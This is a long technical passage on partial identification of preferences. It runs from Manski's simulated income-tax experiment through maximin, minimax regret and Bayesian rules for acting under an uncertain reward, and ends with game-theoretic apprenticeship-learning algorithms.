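Logit choice gives a single answer, an equal split of travellers among the three options, so the share of drivers falls to a third. Scheid, Wan and colleagues (2026) use this well-known example in *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* to show how logit can mislead, since a red bus should mainly take passengers from the blue one. The list of rankings lets us assume, more plausibly, that nobody ranks the car between two buses that differ only in colour. This removes the third and fourth rankings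 and keeps the share of drivers at exactly 50 per cent. Both predictions fit the original data perfectly, and only outside knowledge about buses favours the second.

Richer data don't always fully identify preferences. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, found that when people choose from varying budgets, the mixture of rankings is only partially identified, even if everyone prefers more of each product characteristic. Kitamura and Stoye (2019), in *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models*, derived tight bounds on consumer demand at new budgets without restricting how preferences differ between consumers.

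When options have many attributes, there may be infinitely many types of person to list. A researcher could search over a fixed grid of types, but Scheid and colleagues warn that this can make the interval too narrow. They prove that if the observed choices impose $r$ restrictions, a mixture of at most $r + 2$ types can produce any value in the true interval, as long as the types aren't limited to a fixed grid. Kline and Tamer (2022) point out in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification* that researchers who can't derive the exact set may use a larger one that is easier to work out. This is safer than using a set that is too small, because the larger set still contains the truth under the same assumptions, though it supports weaker conclusions.

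### Manski's income-tax experiment

Economists who study taxes largely agree that higher rates make people work less. Theory alone doesn't imply this, because someone whose hourly take-home pay falls may work longer to make up the loss. In the 1920s, prominent economists held the opposite view. In *Identification of income–leisure preferences and evaluation of income tax policy*, Manski (2014) suspected that the modern consensus came from the models, most of which assume that hours rise or fall steadily with take-home pay and that everyone in a broad group responds alike. Manski simulated a population with known preferences to find out how much could be learned from the data without such assumptions.

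The existing tax is 20 per cent of income up to $100,000 and 30 per cent of anything above. The proposed tax is 25 per cent of all income. Someone who earns $200,000 pays $50,000 under either tax. The proposal raises the tax on incomes below $200,000 and lowers it on incomes above. There are eight full-time wages, from $50,000 to $400,000 in steps of $50,000, and 90 per cent of people are at the lowest two. Everyone chooses whether to work full-time, three-quarters time, half-time or not at all, and has no income besides wages.

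Everyone's utility has the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form, a standard formula for trading one good against another:

$$U = \left[\alpha \left(\frac{Y}{400{,}000}\right)^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is income after tax and $L$ is the fraction of time left for leisure. The weight $\alpha$ measures how much the person cares about income, and $\rho$ measures how readily they accept income in place of leisure, or the reverse. The population has 20 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\rho$, equally common at every wage. The existing tax raises $7,652 per head and the proposed tax would raise $9,211. An analyst has to predict the revenue from the proposed tax, knowing people's wages and, from the second row onwards, their current hours.

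| What the analyst uses | Bounds on revenue per head | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Wages only | $0 to $18,969 | $18,969 |
| Current hours, and the assumption that more income and leisure are better | $593 to $18,969 | $18,376 |
| Also: equal distributions of preferences within each of two wage groups | $3,744 to $14,149 | $10,405 |
| Also: CES utility for everyone | $6,883 to $10,444 | $3,561 |
| Also: the same $\rho$ for everyone in a wage group | No distribution fits the higher-wage group | |

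The bounds in the first row are the revenue if nobody works and if everyone works full time.

The second row uses Samuelson's argument. Someone with a full-time wage of $300,000 who works three-quarter time keeps $167,500 now and would keep $168,750 under the proposal. At half time, they would keep $115,000 now and $112,500 under the proposal. They already prefer three-quarter time to half time, and the proposal would make three-quarter time better and half time worse, so they won't cut their hours to half time. They won't stop working either, since that pays nothing under both taxes, but they might go full time.

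This reasoning applies only to people with full-time wages of at least $200,000, who make up 5 per cent of the population. For everyone else, the proposal raises the tax on any amount of work, and their current hours rule nothing out. The upper bound doesn't change, because switching to full-time work is always consistent with liking more income and more leisure.

In the third row, the analyst assumes that the mixture of preferences does not vary with wage among people with wages up to $200,000, or among people with higher wages. People with different wages face different options, so each wage level adds equations about the same unknown mixture. Manski illustrates this with three doctors whose records, taken separately, put their patients' chance of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If all the patients have the same chance, it must lie between 0.5 and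 0.6.

This row was the hardest to calculate. Each wage group faces 24 combinations of income and leisure, which people could rank in about $6.2 \times 10^{23}$ ways. Assuming that more is better leaves 7,654 rankings for the lower-wage group and 4,000 for the higher-wage group, few enough for a linear programme.

For the fourth row, Manski allowed 21,311 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\rho$. Many of these combinations lead to the same hours as one another under both taxes, so 108 patterns of choice were enough to describe the lower-wage group and 99 were enough for the higher-wage group.

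### How much the choices contributed

Data on current hours, combined only with the assumption that more is better, removed 3 per cent of the original interval. Assuming equal preferences removed another 42 per cent, and assuming the CES formula removed a further 36 per cent, which left 19 per cent. Most of the narrowing therefore came from the stronger assumptions.

Without data on anyone's hours, those assumptions would not have narrowed the range of possible revenue. It could still be anywhere from zero to $18,969, because everyone might care almost entirely about leisure or almost entirely about income. The assumptions helped by making the hours of people at one wage evidence about people at another.

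The bounds in the third and fourth rows contain the true figure because Manski built the population to satisfy the assumptions behind them. Analysts of real taxpayers have no guarantee that those assumptions hold. In Manski's view, standard theory supports only the assumption that more is better, and researchers have adopted stronger ones to make estimation tractable. An analyst who assumes only that more is better can use only the second row, which is almost useless as a forecast.

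### What an empty set reveals

The last row of the table shows that data can sometimes expose a false assumption. Manski's population had five different values of $\rho$ at every wage, so it was wrong to assume a single value for each group. The data exposed this because no mixture of preferences with a single $\rho$ could explain the hours of the higher-wage group.

This check can miss a false assumption even with perfect data, and the assumption may then make the set misleadingly small. Manski reports a contradiction only for the higher-wage group, 3 per cent of the population, although the assumption was just as false for the other 97 per cent. A correct assumption can also seem to fail. Kline and Tamer note that sampling error can push an estimated lower bound above the estimated upper bound, which makes the set look empty when the true set is not.

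When a set really is empty, the analyst still has to work out which assumption failed. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) gives an example about a food-delivery app. Half the users prefer a sushi restaurant called Aki and half prefer a pizzeria. The app adds an expensive second sushi restaurant, which nobody orders from, and shows it mainly to people who have ordered sushi before. Aki is chosen by 10 per cent of users who see only the original two restaurants and by 90 per cent of those who see all three.

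Manski's 2007 method assumes that the groups who see different menus have the same mixture of preferences. Under that assumption, no mixture of rankings fits the choices, because a longer menu can't make more people rank Aki first. The assumption is false here because of how the app assigned the menus. Every user is consistent, and half of them would choose Aki from either menu, but an analyst who accepted the assumption might conclude that users are irrational and that the expensive restaurant works as a decoy.

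Wang drops this assumption and uses the frequency of each menu as extra data. Each menu goes to half the users, so 45 per cent of all users chose Aki from three restaurants and 5 per cent chose it from two. All of them prefer Aki to the pizzeria, so exactly 50 per cent of users would choose Aki from the two-restaurant menu. Between 45 and 50 per cent would choose it from the longer menu, because the 5 per cent might have preferred the third restaurant.

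Wang also proves that if menus can depend on preferences in any way, consistent people can produce any pattern of choices. The set is then never empty, so the analyst loses the warning that an empty set would give. Tax data may have the same problem as the app's data because, as Manski points out, American states and cities may set their taxes partly according to what their residents want.

### Equal predictions, unequal welfare

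A government that wants to know whether a tax reform would make people better off needs more than a forecast of how many hours they will work. Suppose two people who each earn $50,000 would work full time with or without the reform, and each would lose $2,500 a year to it. One may miss the money much more than the other, but their hours wouldn't reveal the difference.

The simulated population has the same problem on a larger scale. The 108 patterns of choice in the lower-wage group cover thousands of combinations of $\alpha$ and $\rho$, and combinations that share a pattern can imply different effects on welfare. Manski adds that to total welfare across people, the government must choose a common scale for their utilities, which their rankings don't supply. This gap between choices and welfare also matters for a program that acts on someone's behalf, because it predicts the person's choices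 only in order to serve them well.

Manski suggests tightening the bounds by observing each person in several situations, which adds an equation for every sequence of choices. Researchers could follow people as their wages change or ask them what they would do under different taxes. Governments could also assign taxes at random, as the United States did in its negative income tax experiments of the 1970s. The first two methods need assumptions of their own, because people plan ahead, so this year's hours may depend on next year's expected wage, and because answers to hypothetical questions depend on how people picture the situation.

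### The dispute over bounds and point estimates

Many economists still want a single number, with some reason. The statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed in 1954 that survey analysts allow for the largest error that missing answers could cause. Cochran later judged the resulting margins too large to be useful. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) raises the related objection that worst-case analysis over an identified set may yield no policy recommendation, especially when there are many options.

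Strong assumptions also sometimes predict well. Scheid and colleagues recall that in the 1970s Daniel McFadden used a logit model to predict, extremely accurately, how travellers would respond to BART, the San Francisco area's new rail system. Bounds can overstate a researcher's uncertainty because they are computed only from formal assumptions, and Kline and Tamer observe that researchers usually believe more than those assumptions state.

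Researchers can also get a single number by asking a narrower question. Suppose some people take a training course only because they received an invitation. With a few assumptions, researchers can estimate the local average treatment effect, which is the average effect of the course on this group. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke count such work as part of a "credibility revolution" in economics. Manski thinks researchers who do this give up relevance for certitude, because whoever decides whether to offer the course to everyone needs to know its effect on everyone.

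Manski attributes much of the demand for single numbers to incentives. Other scientists reward strong new findings and the public rewards simple analyses with clear recommendations, which tempts researchers to assume more than they can defend. He calls this temptation the lure of incredible certitude. To those who complain that bounds are wide, he replies that researchers should face up to what their data and credible assumptions can't establish. Kline and Tamer add that researchers who insist on a single number may have to abandon a question that bounds could partly answer.

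An older argument is that scientists should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. Milton Friedman wrote in 1953 that choosing among equally well-supported hypotheses must be partly arbitrary, but that simplicity and fruitfulness are sensible criteria. Ng and Russell's penalty applies a preference for simplicity by favouring rewards that are zero in most states.

Manski answers that "simplicity" is vague and that nobody has given a serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more often true. He adds that Friedman never considered reporting the predictions of every hypothesis that fits. Manski accepts that simplicity can be a clear and relevant criterion for comparing algorithms by how much computation they need. Some machine-learning theorists also defend simple hypotheses as a sound way to learn from limited samples. Their argument is about sampling error, so it doesn't help to choose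 between two rewards that would fit equally well with unlimited data.

McFadden's success is better evidence for the other side, but it is a single case. Logit worked for the railway but fails for the red bus, and an analyst couldn't have known which to expect from choices made before either began running. For the bus, the analyst could get the right answer from a weaker, more believable assumption about colour.

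Whether an interval is too wide also depends on the decision. Even the narrowest bounds in the tax experiment, $6,883 to $10,444, include the $7,652 that the existing tax raises, so the analyst can't tell whether the reform would raise more money or less. A government that needed only $6,500 per head could adopt the reform without worrying about revenue. When the bounds don't settle a decision, Manski recommends applying a decision rule such as maximin or minimax regret to the whole set, without first choosing one hypothesis to believe.

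## Rules for choosing when several rewards remain possible

Maximin and minimax regret both rank policies by their worst performance over the identified set, but they measure performance differently and often select different policies. The main alternative is to average over the set, weighting each reward by its probability. All three rules can be applied by hand to the earlier two-feature example. The person's reward is $w x_1 + (1-w)x_2$, their past choices are consistent with any $w$ from 1/3 to 0.6, and the program can choose P = (12, 0), Q = (0, 9) or R = (4.5, 4.5).

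### What dominance can settle

Some choices need none of these rules. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the identified set and $V_r(\pi)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. Policy $\pi'$ dominates policy $\pi$ if

$$V_r(\pi') \geq V_r(\pi) \text{ for every } r \text{ in } \mathcal{R}, \text{ and } V_r(\pi') > V_r(\pi) \text{ for at least one.}$$

Almost all decision theorists agree that nobody should knowingly choose a dominated policy. In the example, a unit of $x_2$ is worth at least 2/3 of a unit and at most 2 units of $x_1$. P therefore dominates (10, 1), which gives up two units of $x_1$ for one of $x_2$. P doesn't dominate (11, 1), which gives up only one unit of $x_1$ for one of $x_2$, because that trade is good under some weights in the set and bad under others.

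Kasy (2016), in *Partial Identification, Distributional Preferences, and the Welfare Ranking of Policies*, studied how many policies can be ranked if one ranks above another only when it is better under every member of the set. Many pairs have no ranking under this rule. The difference between two policies can be drawn as an arrow, as can each member of the set. The first policy is better under a given member if the difference arrow is less than 90 degrees from that member's arrow, so it ranks higher only if this holds for every member. The more widely the members' arrows spread, the fewer pairs can be ranked.

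Suppose a budget restricts the program to options with $x_1 + x_2 = 12$. Moving along this line swaps one feature for the other, one for one, which helps the person if $w$ is above 0.5 and hurts them if it is below, so dominance can't rank any two options on the line. If $x_2$ costs three times as much, the line becomes $x_1 + 3x_2 = 12$. Each unit of $x_2$ then replaces three units of $x_1$, which are worth more under every reward that remains possible, so dominance ranks every option on the line, with (12, 0) at the top.

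Kasy proved general versions of both results for policies that decide who receives a treatment. Under one budget constraint, dominance can't rank any pair of policies if and only if the data are consistent with benefits being proportional to costs. It can rank every pair only if the policies differ along a single dimension. A program that can vary its behaviour in several ways will therefore usually face pairs that dominance can't rank.

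Kasy's own application was Project STAR, an experiment that randomly assigned pupils to small or large classes. Some pupils switched classes, so the data gave only bounds on the effects of class size. Assuming only random assignment, Kasy couldn't rank the alternative policies. With further assumptions about the direction of the effects, smaller classes for everyone were an improvement, but moving teachers towards poorer pupils was a clear improvement only if the goal was to raise low scores.

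None of P, Q and R dominates another. P is the best of the three if $w$ is above 3/7, about 0.43, and Q is the best if $w$ is below that. No rule can guarantee the better choice without knowing $w$. Manski concludes that a choice among undominated policies can be reasonable but never provably optimal. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting". They add that decision theory doesn't rank any of the usual rules as more intelligent than the others.

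### Maximin, minimax regret and averaging

Maximin picks the policy whose lowest value is highest:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} V_r(\pi)$$

Minimax regret first compares each policy with the best one for the same reward, then picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left[ \max_{\pi'} V_r(\pi') - V_r(\pi) \right]$$

Averaging needs a prior $p$, a probability distribution over the rewards in the set, and picks the policy with the highest expected value under it:

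$$\max_{\pi} \int V_r(\pi)\, dp(r)$$

In the example, the lowest values and largest regrets all occur at the ends of the interval, so the two endpoint weights are enough to calculate them.

| Option | Reward if $w = 1/3$ | Reward if $w = 0.6$ | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 7.2 | 4 | 2 |
| Q | 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| R | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.7 |

Maximin chooses R and minimax regret chooses P. Averaging depends only on the prior's mean, because rewards are linear in $w$. If every weight in the interval is equally likely, the mean is 7/15. At that weight P is worth 5.6, Q 4.8 and R 4.5, so an averaging program chooses P. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) points out that planning with an average over rewards is the same as planning with the average reward. An averaging program therefore acts on one reward function, as the program that chose Q did, although it picks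 that function differently.

Maximin ranks options only by their lowest value. Suppose the program could also choose (212, −100), which is worth 4 if $w = 1/3$ and 87.2 if $w = 0.6$. Maximin would still select R, because R is worth half a point more if $w = 1/3$. In a 1951 review of a book by Abraham Wald, the statistician Leonard Savage criticised this pessimism and suggested minimax regret instead.

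Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer minimax regret for a similar reason. Minimax regret penalises a policy under a reward only if another policy would have done better under that same reward. It also gives a guarantee that averaging lacks. With P, neither of the other options would have given the person more than 2 extra, whatever $w$ is.

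But an option's regret depends on what else is available. Suppose the program is offered a fourth option, T = (−6, 15), which is worth 8 if $w = 1/3$ and 2.4 if $w = 0.6$. The largest regrets become 4 for P, 3.6 for Q, 3.5 for R and 4.8 for T. Minimax regret now selects R instead of P, even though P and R are unchanged and the program rejects T. Standard theories of rational choice rule out such reversals. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that they are legitimate because a robust choice necessarily depends on its context. In this example, adding T means that P could fall further short of the best available option than before. Maximin and averaging avoid these reversals because they score each option independently of the others.

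### Choosing by lottery

R looks worse if the program can randomise. Suppose it takes P with probability 3/7 and Q otherwise. The expected reward is

$$\frac{3}{7}(12w) + \frac{4}{7}(9 - 9w) = \frac{36}{7} \approx 5.14$$

whatever $w$ is. This lottery dominates R, which gives 4.5 whatever $w$ is, and no other lottery over the three options has a higher lowest value. Maximin therefore switches from R to the lottery.

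The minimax regret choice is also a mixture of P and Q, but in different proportions. If the program takes P with probability $q$ and Q otherwise, its regret is $2q$ at $w = 1/3$ and $3.6(1-q)$ at $w = 0.6$. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $q = 9/14$. The largest regret is then about 1.29, compared with 2 for P alone.

Manski derives the same kind of split for a planner who divides patients between two treatments with uncertain benefits, to limit the damage if either treatment turns out to be the worse one. Applying Manski's formula to the bounds on P and Q gives P a share of exactly 9/14. In Manski's case, maximin gives everyone the same treatment, because both treatments could be at their worst together. But maximin also gains from mixing P and Q, because P is at its worst when Q is at its best.

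The 5.14 is an average over the lottery. Each time, the person receives either P or Q, and if $w = 0.6$ and Q is drawn, they get 3.6, which is less than R would have given them. The average is a better guide when the program faces the same choice many times and can alternate between P and Q.

### Rewards have no common scale

These results all assume that the two weights in the reward add up to 1. Rescaling a reward does not change an optimal chooser's decisions, so the program could multiply each reward in the set by a different positive number and they would all still fit the data.

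If the program instead gives $x_2$ a weight of 1, the reward is $k x_1 + x_2$. Dividing the old weights by $1-w$ shows that $k$ is between 0.5 and 1.5. P is then worth between 6 and 18, Q is always worth 9, and R is worth between 6.75 and 11.25. If the program gives $x_1$ a weight of 1, the reward is $x_1 + j x_2$, with $j$ between 2/3 and 2. P is then always worth 12, Q is worth between 6 and 18, and R is worth between 7.5 and 13.5. The next table shows the results, with numbers in the order P, Q, R.

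| Scale | Lowest values | Maximin takes | Largest regrets | Minimax regret takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to 1 | 4, 3.6, 4.5 | R | 2, 3.6, 2.7 | P |
| Weight of 1 on $x_2$ | 6, 9, 6.75 | Q | 3, 9, 6.75 | P |
| Weight of 1 on $x_1$ | 12, 6, 7.5 | P | 6, 6, 4.5 | R |

The person, the evidence and the options are the same in every row. Under maximin, each of the three options wins once.

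The choice of scale matters because both rules compare numbers across reward functions. On the original scale, maximin ranks P above Q because P's 4 under one reward exceeds Q's 3.6 under another. We can infer from the person's choices which option they prefer under each hypothesis about $w$, but not whether 4 under one hypothesis is better for them than 3.6 under another. Economists face the same difficulty when they add up welfare across people.

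Choosing a scale means assuming that some change does the person the same amount of good under every reward in the set. If the weight on $x_1$ is fixed at 1, that change is one extra unit of $x_1$. If the weights add up to 1, it is one extra unit of both features together.

Researchers usually present the scale as a convention. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses weights that add up to 1 in some places and a weight vector of length 1 in others, and describes the two as equivalent. They are equivalent for recording one person's ranking. They also lead to the same choices in the example, R under maximin and P under minimax regret, but the table shows that two scales can lead to different choices. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) gives the lowest outcome a utility of 0 and the highest a utility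 of 1, and notes that this doesn't affect preferences. That is true of each utility function alone, but a worst-case rule applied to many of them also needs the gap between the lowest and highest outcomes to matter equally under all of them.

Measuring every option in a tangible unit, such as money, avoids dependence on how each utility function is scaled, but someone still has to choose the unit, and that choice can change the decision. In *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (2015), a person who is unsure of their own utility function finds a gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that would be just as good, under each candidate function and values the gamble at the smallest. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* includes a similar rule. In the table, measuring the options in units of $x_1$ gives the last row, where maximin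 chooses P, and measuring them in units of $x_2$ gives the middle row, where it chooses Q.

Averaging has the same weakness. Suppose the program assigns a 60 per cent probability to $w$ being 1/3 and a 40 per cent probability to it being 0.6. If the weights add up to 1, P averages 5.28 and Q averages 5.04, so the program chooses P. If the weight on $x_1$ is instead fixed at 1, P is worth 12 and Q averages 13.2, so it chooses Q.

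Dominance doesn't depend on how each reward is scaled, because it compares two options only under the same reward. For the other rules, a logit model of choice partly solves the scaling problem by using the frequencies of a person's choices to measure each candidate reward relative to the noise in those choices. This puts the rewards in the same unit only if the noise is equally large under each of them, which we can't confirm from the choices.

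### Comparing with a baseline

Adding a different constant to each reward function can also change which option maximin chooses. Suppose the constant falls steadily from 3 at $w = 1/3$ to 0 at $w = 0.6$. Each reward function still ranks the options as before, but P's lowest value rises to 7 while R's stays at 4.5, so maximin chooses P instead of R. Potential shaping can have the same effect in a Markov decision process, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return under a given reward function, but that amount can differ between reward functions in the set.

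The usual cure is to measure every policy against a baseline policy $\pi_b$:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left[ V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_b) \right]$$

Any constant appears in both terms and cancels. Regret cancels constants in the same way, because it subtracts one return from another.

The choice then depends heavily on the baseline. If Q is the baseline, Q scores 0, while at worst P scores −2 and R scores −1.5, so maximin chooses Q. With P as the baseline it chooses P, and with R it chooses R. *Inverse Reward Design* describes the general pattern for two actions, where a robot that plans for the worst case takes the baseline action unless the other is better under every reward in the set.

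The robot in that paper moved around a grid and planned against the worst of several plausible rewards. The researchers compared three baselines: staying at the starting point, the behaviour that the designer's reward produced in training, and an average over the possible routes. The training behaviour worked best. They thought this was because the test grids closely resembled the training grids, and they expected the right baseline to depend on the situation.

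Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove the dependence on scale. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0), which might represent leaving things as they are. It is worth 0 under every weight and on every scale, so subtracting it changes nothing, and maximin still chooses R, Q or P depending on the row of the table. But rescaling can't turn a gain over the baseline into a loss, so a guarantee that the person will never do worse than the baseline holds on any scale. The size of any guaranteed gain still depends on the scale.

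The program could remove the effects of both added constants and scale by rescaling each reward so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. In the example, P is the worst option if $w = 1/3$, Q if $w = 0.6$ and R if $w = 3/7$. All three options then have a lowest score of 0 and a largest regret of 1, so neither measure distinguishes between them.

### The charge of inaction

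Critics of worst-case rules say that a cautious enough program will never do anything. The extreme case is a set that contains both a reward $r$ and its negative, $-r$. Any gain over the program's baseline under one is an equal loss under the other. No policy can then guarantee an improvement, so maximin gives the program no reason to leave the baseline.

Minimax regret does little better. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest returns available under $r$. A policy with return $V$ under $r$ has a regret of $M - V$ under $r$ and $V - m$ under $-r$. These regrets add up to $M - m$, so the larger one is at least $(M - m)/2$. Minimizing it gives a policy whose return is halfway between $M$ and $m$, such as tossing a coin between the best and worst policies, which is hardly more useful than standing still.

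A reward and its negative can both fit the same behaviour if the choice model is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that someone who competently pursues $r$ acts exactly like someone who wants $-r$ and always does the opposite of what would achieve it. Preferring simple explanations doesn't separate the two, because reversing both the goal and the planning adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and co-authors that extends the calculation above. If every reward function remains possible, for any policy there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

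Assuming optimal choice usually rules out the negative of the true reward, but it leaves the sign of the reward undetermined for anything the observed choices never involved. In *Inverse Reward Design*, the training grids contained no lava, so positive and negative weights on lava fitted the designer's reward equally well. The cautious robot avoided lava, as its designer would have wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges that the robot would avoid a pot of gold for the same reason.

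Using a baseline addresses the objection that caution can lead to harmful inaction, but only if the baseline is acceptable. If the baseline is the person's current arrangements and they are losing something every day under them, a program that keeps to those arrangements does harm even though it meets its guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline.

Minimax regret counts a missed opportunity as a loss, so it can lead a robot to take a risk that maximin would rule out. Suppose crossing some unfamiliar ground could be worth anything from −10 to 30, and going round it is worth 0. A robot using maximin goes round, because −10 is worse than 0. A robot using minimax regret crosses, because going round could forfeit 30 while crossing could lose only 10. This comparison assumes that the two ends of the range are roughly right and on the same scale. If the range ran from −40 to 30, the robot using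 minimax regret would go round as well.

Researchers can also shrink the set. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) includes a mechanism for doing so, because worst-case decisions may be too conservative when the set is large. Armstrong and Mindermann think that programs will need "normative assumptions" about how people's goals relate to their behaviour, which observation can't supply. But stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. Dominitz and Manski warn that when the set is too small, some good options wrongly appear to be dominated. If the program in the example assumed that $w$ was at least 0.45, P would dominate both Q and R. If $w$ were really 0.4, the person would get 4.8 from P instead of 5.4 from Q.

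Asking the person is often the best response. In the example, it would be enough to ask whether they would rather have P or Q. Regan and Boutilier ask whether the reward for a particular action in a particular state exceeds some number, which a person can answer by choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble. They use regret to decide what to ask, so the person needn't specify parts of the reward that make little difference to the decision. Asking relies on somebody being available to answer before the program has to act, and on the answers fitting the choice model. It can't help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because if the link between wants and behaviour is unknown, an answer is more behaviour that both $r$ and $-r$ can explain.

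### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians object that worst-case rules ignore how likely each reward is, which a prior would take into account. Suppose experience with similar people shows that $w$ is nearly always close to 0.55. P would then be worth about 6.6 to a typical person, compared with 4.5 for R. A program that uses maximin to choose outright would still pick R as long as $w = 1/3$ remains possible, however unlikely that is.

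They can add that a program following the worst-case rules already acts like a Bayesian whose prior for $w$ has a mean of 3/7. Under that prior, P and Q have the same expected reward, and both lotteries calculated earlier are among the choices with the highest expected reward. The 3/7 comes from the features of P and Q, so it would change if the program faced different options, even though the person would be the same.

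The reply is that data can never correct a prior within the identified set. By Bayes' rule, after the program observes data $D$, the relative probability of two rewards is

$$\frac{p(r_1 \mid D)}{p(r_2 \mid D)} = \frac{p(D \mid r_1)}{p(D \mid r_2)} \times \frac{p(r_1)}{p(r_2)}.$$

If both rewards are in the identified set, they give the data the same probability, so the data don't change the program's odds between them. Suppose two programs have priors over the interval [1/3, 0.6], one with a mean of 0.4 and the other with a mean of 0.5. One takes Q and the other takes P, and they will still disagree after watching the person repeat the original choices a million times. In most statistical problems, enough data would make them agree.

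A Bayesian analysis can hide this dependence. In *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, Moon and Schorfheide (2012) showed that, in large samples, the range a Bayesian reports as most probable omits part of the estimated identified set. In the example, a program that assigned equal probability to all weights and reported a 90 per cent range would omit a tenth of the interval, although the omitted weights fit the choices perfectly. Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting the identified set and the prior within it alongside the Bayesian results.

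The strength of the reply depends on where the prior comes from. A prior based on other people's choices contains information, but it helps only if this person resembles them. The same kind of assumption narrowed the bounds in Manski's tax experiment. Without such a source, the prior is a guess, which Dominitz and Manski consider the usual situation in research with missing data.

In *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022) propose a compromise that averages over the quantities data can determine, such as the ends of the interval, and applies a worst-case rule to whatever data cannot determine within it. As the sample grows, the resulting decisions stop depending on the prior.

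Averaging matters because estimates have errors. Suppose the program estimates that the lowest possible weight is 3/7, which would make P the best option throughout the interval, with no regret. Suppose also that the true lower end is equally likely to be 0.05 higher or 0.05 lower. If it is higher, P still has no regret, but if it is lower, P's largest regret is 1.05. Averaging over the two errors gives a regret of about 0.53, whereas treating the estimate as exact gives 0.

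Christensen and colleagues applied their method to 14 randomised trials of job training in various countries to decide whether to offer a programme to young people in Germany. For some groups, the method's recommendation differed from that of a rule that treated the estimates as exact.

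## Algorithms that plan against the whole set of rewards

The worst-case rules were easy to apply to P, Q and R because there were only three options and the extreme values lay at the ends of an interval. A Markov decision process with ten states and five actions already has nearly ten million deterministic policies, and a set of rewards with many unknown weights can have a vast number of corners, so no algorithm can check every combination of policy and corner.

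Most algorithms treat the problem as a game in which a planner picks a policy and an imaginary adversary picks the reward in the set under which that policy does worst. Each player's problem is easier than the whole, since finding the best policy for a fixed reward is ordinary planning. A fixed policy's return is linear in the reward, so the adversary only has to solve a linear programme if the set is defined by linear inequalities. An algorithm can alternate between the two problems until neither player can gain much by changing its choice.

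### Doing at least as well as the demonstrator

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ features and that more of any feature is never worse. Their set contains every list of non-negative weights that add up to 1. The program watches a demonstrator and looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over them:

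$$v^* = \max_{\psi} \min_{w} \left[ w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E \right]$$

Here $\mu(\psi)$ is the vector of expected discounted feature totals for policy $\psi$, and $\mu_E$ is the demonstrator's. The policy may be a lottery over deterministic policies, in which case the program draws one at the start and follows it throughout.

The value $v^*$ is never negative, so the program never does worse than the demonstrator in expectation, whatever the weights. The proof uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem, by which the order of play does not change the value of a game of this kind. If the adversary moves first and announces $w$, the program can reply with an optimal policy for $w$. No demonstrator can beat that policy under the same weights, so the program's gain is at least 0 for every $w$. By the theorem, some single lottery also guarantees a gain of at least 0 when the program moves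 first and the adversary replies.

This argument holds however the demonstrator chose. For example, a demonstrator who always picks R = (4.5, 4.5) is never optimal, because R is not the best option for any weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The lottery that takes P with probability 3/7 and Q otherwise yields an average of 5.14 of each feature, so the program beats this demonstrator by 0.64 for every weight.

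The method uses the demonstrator's behaviour only as a baseline and never to rule out a reward weight. It has no model of how the demonstrator chooses, so a wrong choice model can't invalidate its guarantee. But a guarantee of matching a poor demonstrator is of little use, and any improvement on them has to come from what the designer knew about the features beforehand.

Syed and Schapire find the lottery by starting with equal weights on all features. In each round, the program plans for the current weights, compares the resulting feature totals with the demonstrator's, and shifts weight towards the features on which its policy is furthest behind. The final lottery gives every round's policy the same probability. In the example, the first plan is P, which is ahead on $x_1$ and behind on $x_2$. Weight moves to $x_2$ until Q becomes the better plan, then moves back, and P's share of the rounds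 settles near 3/7. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of $k$. An earlier algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng needed about $k$ times as many rounds. It aimed to match the demonstrator's totals, so its policy performed about as well as the demonstrator's, even when the demonstrator did poorly.

Syed and Schapire compared the game-playing algorithm with Abbeel and Ng's in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and had 1.1 collisions a second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matched that speed and collision rate exactly, while the game-playing algorithm drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions a second. Another demonstrator drove slowly, aimed at other cars and left the road on purpose. The game-playing algorithm instead drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. It drove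 the same way when it had no demonstrator.

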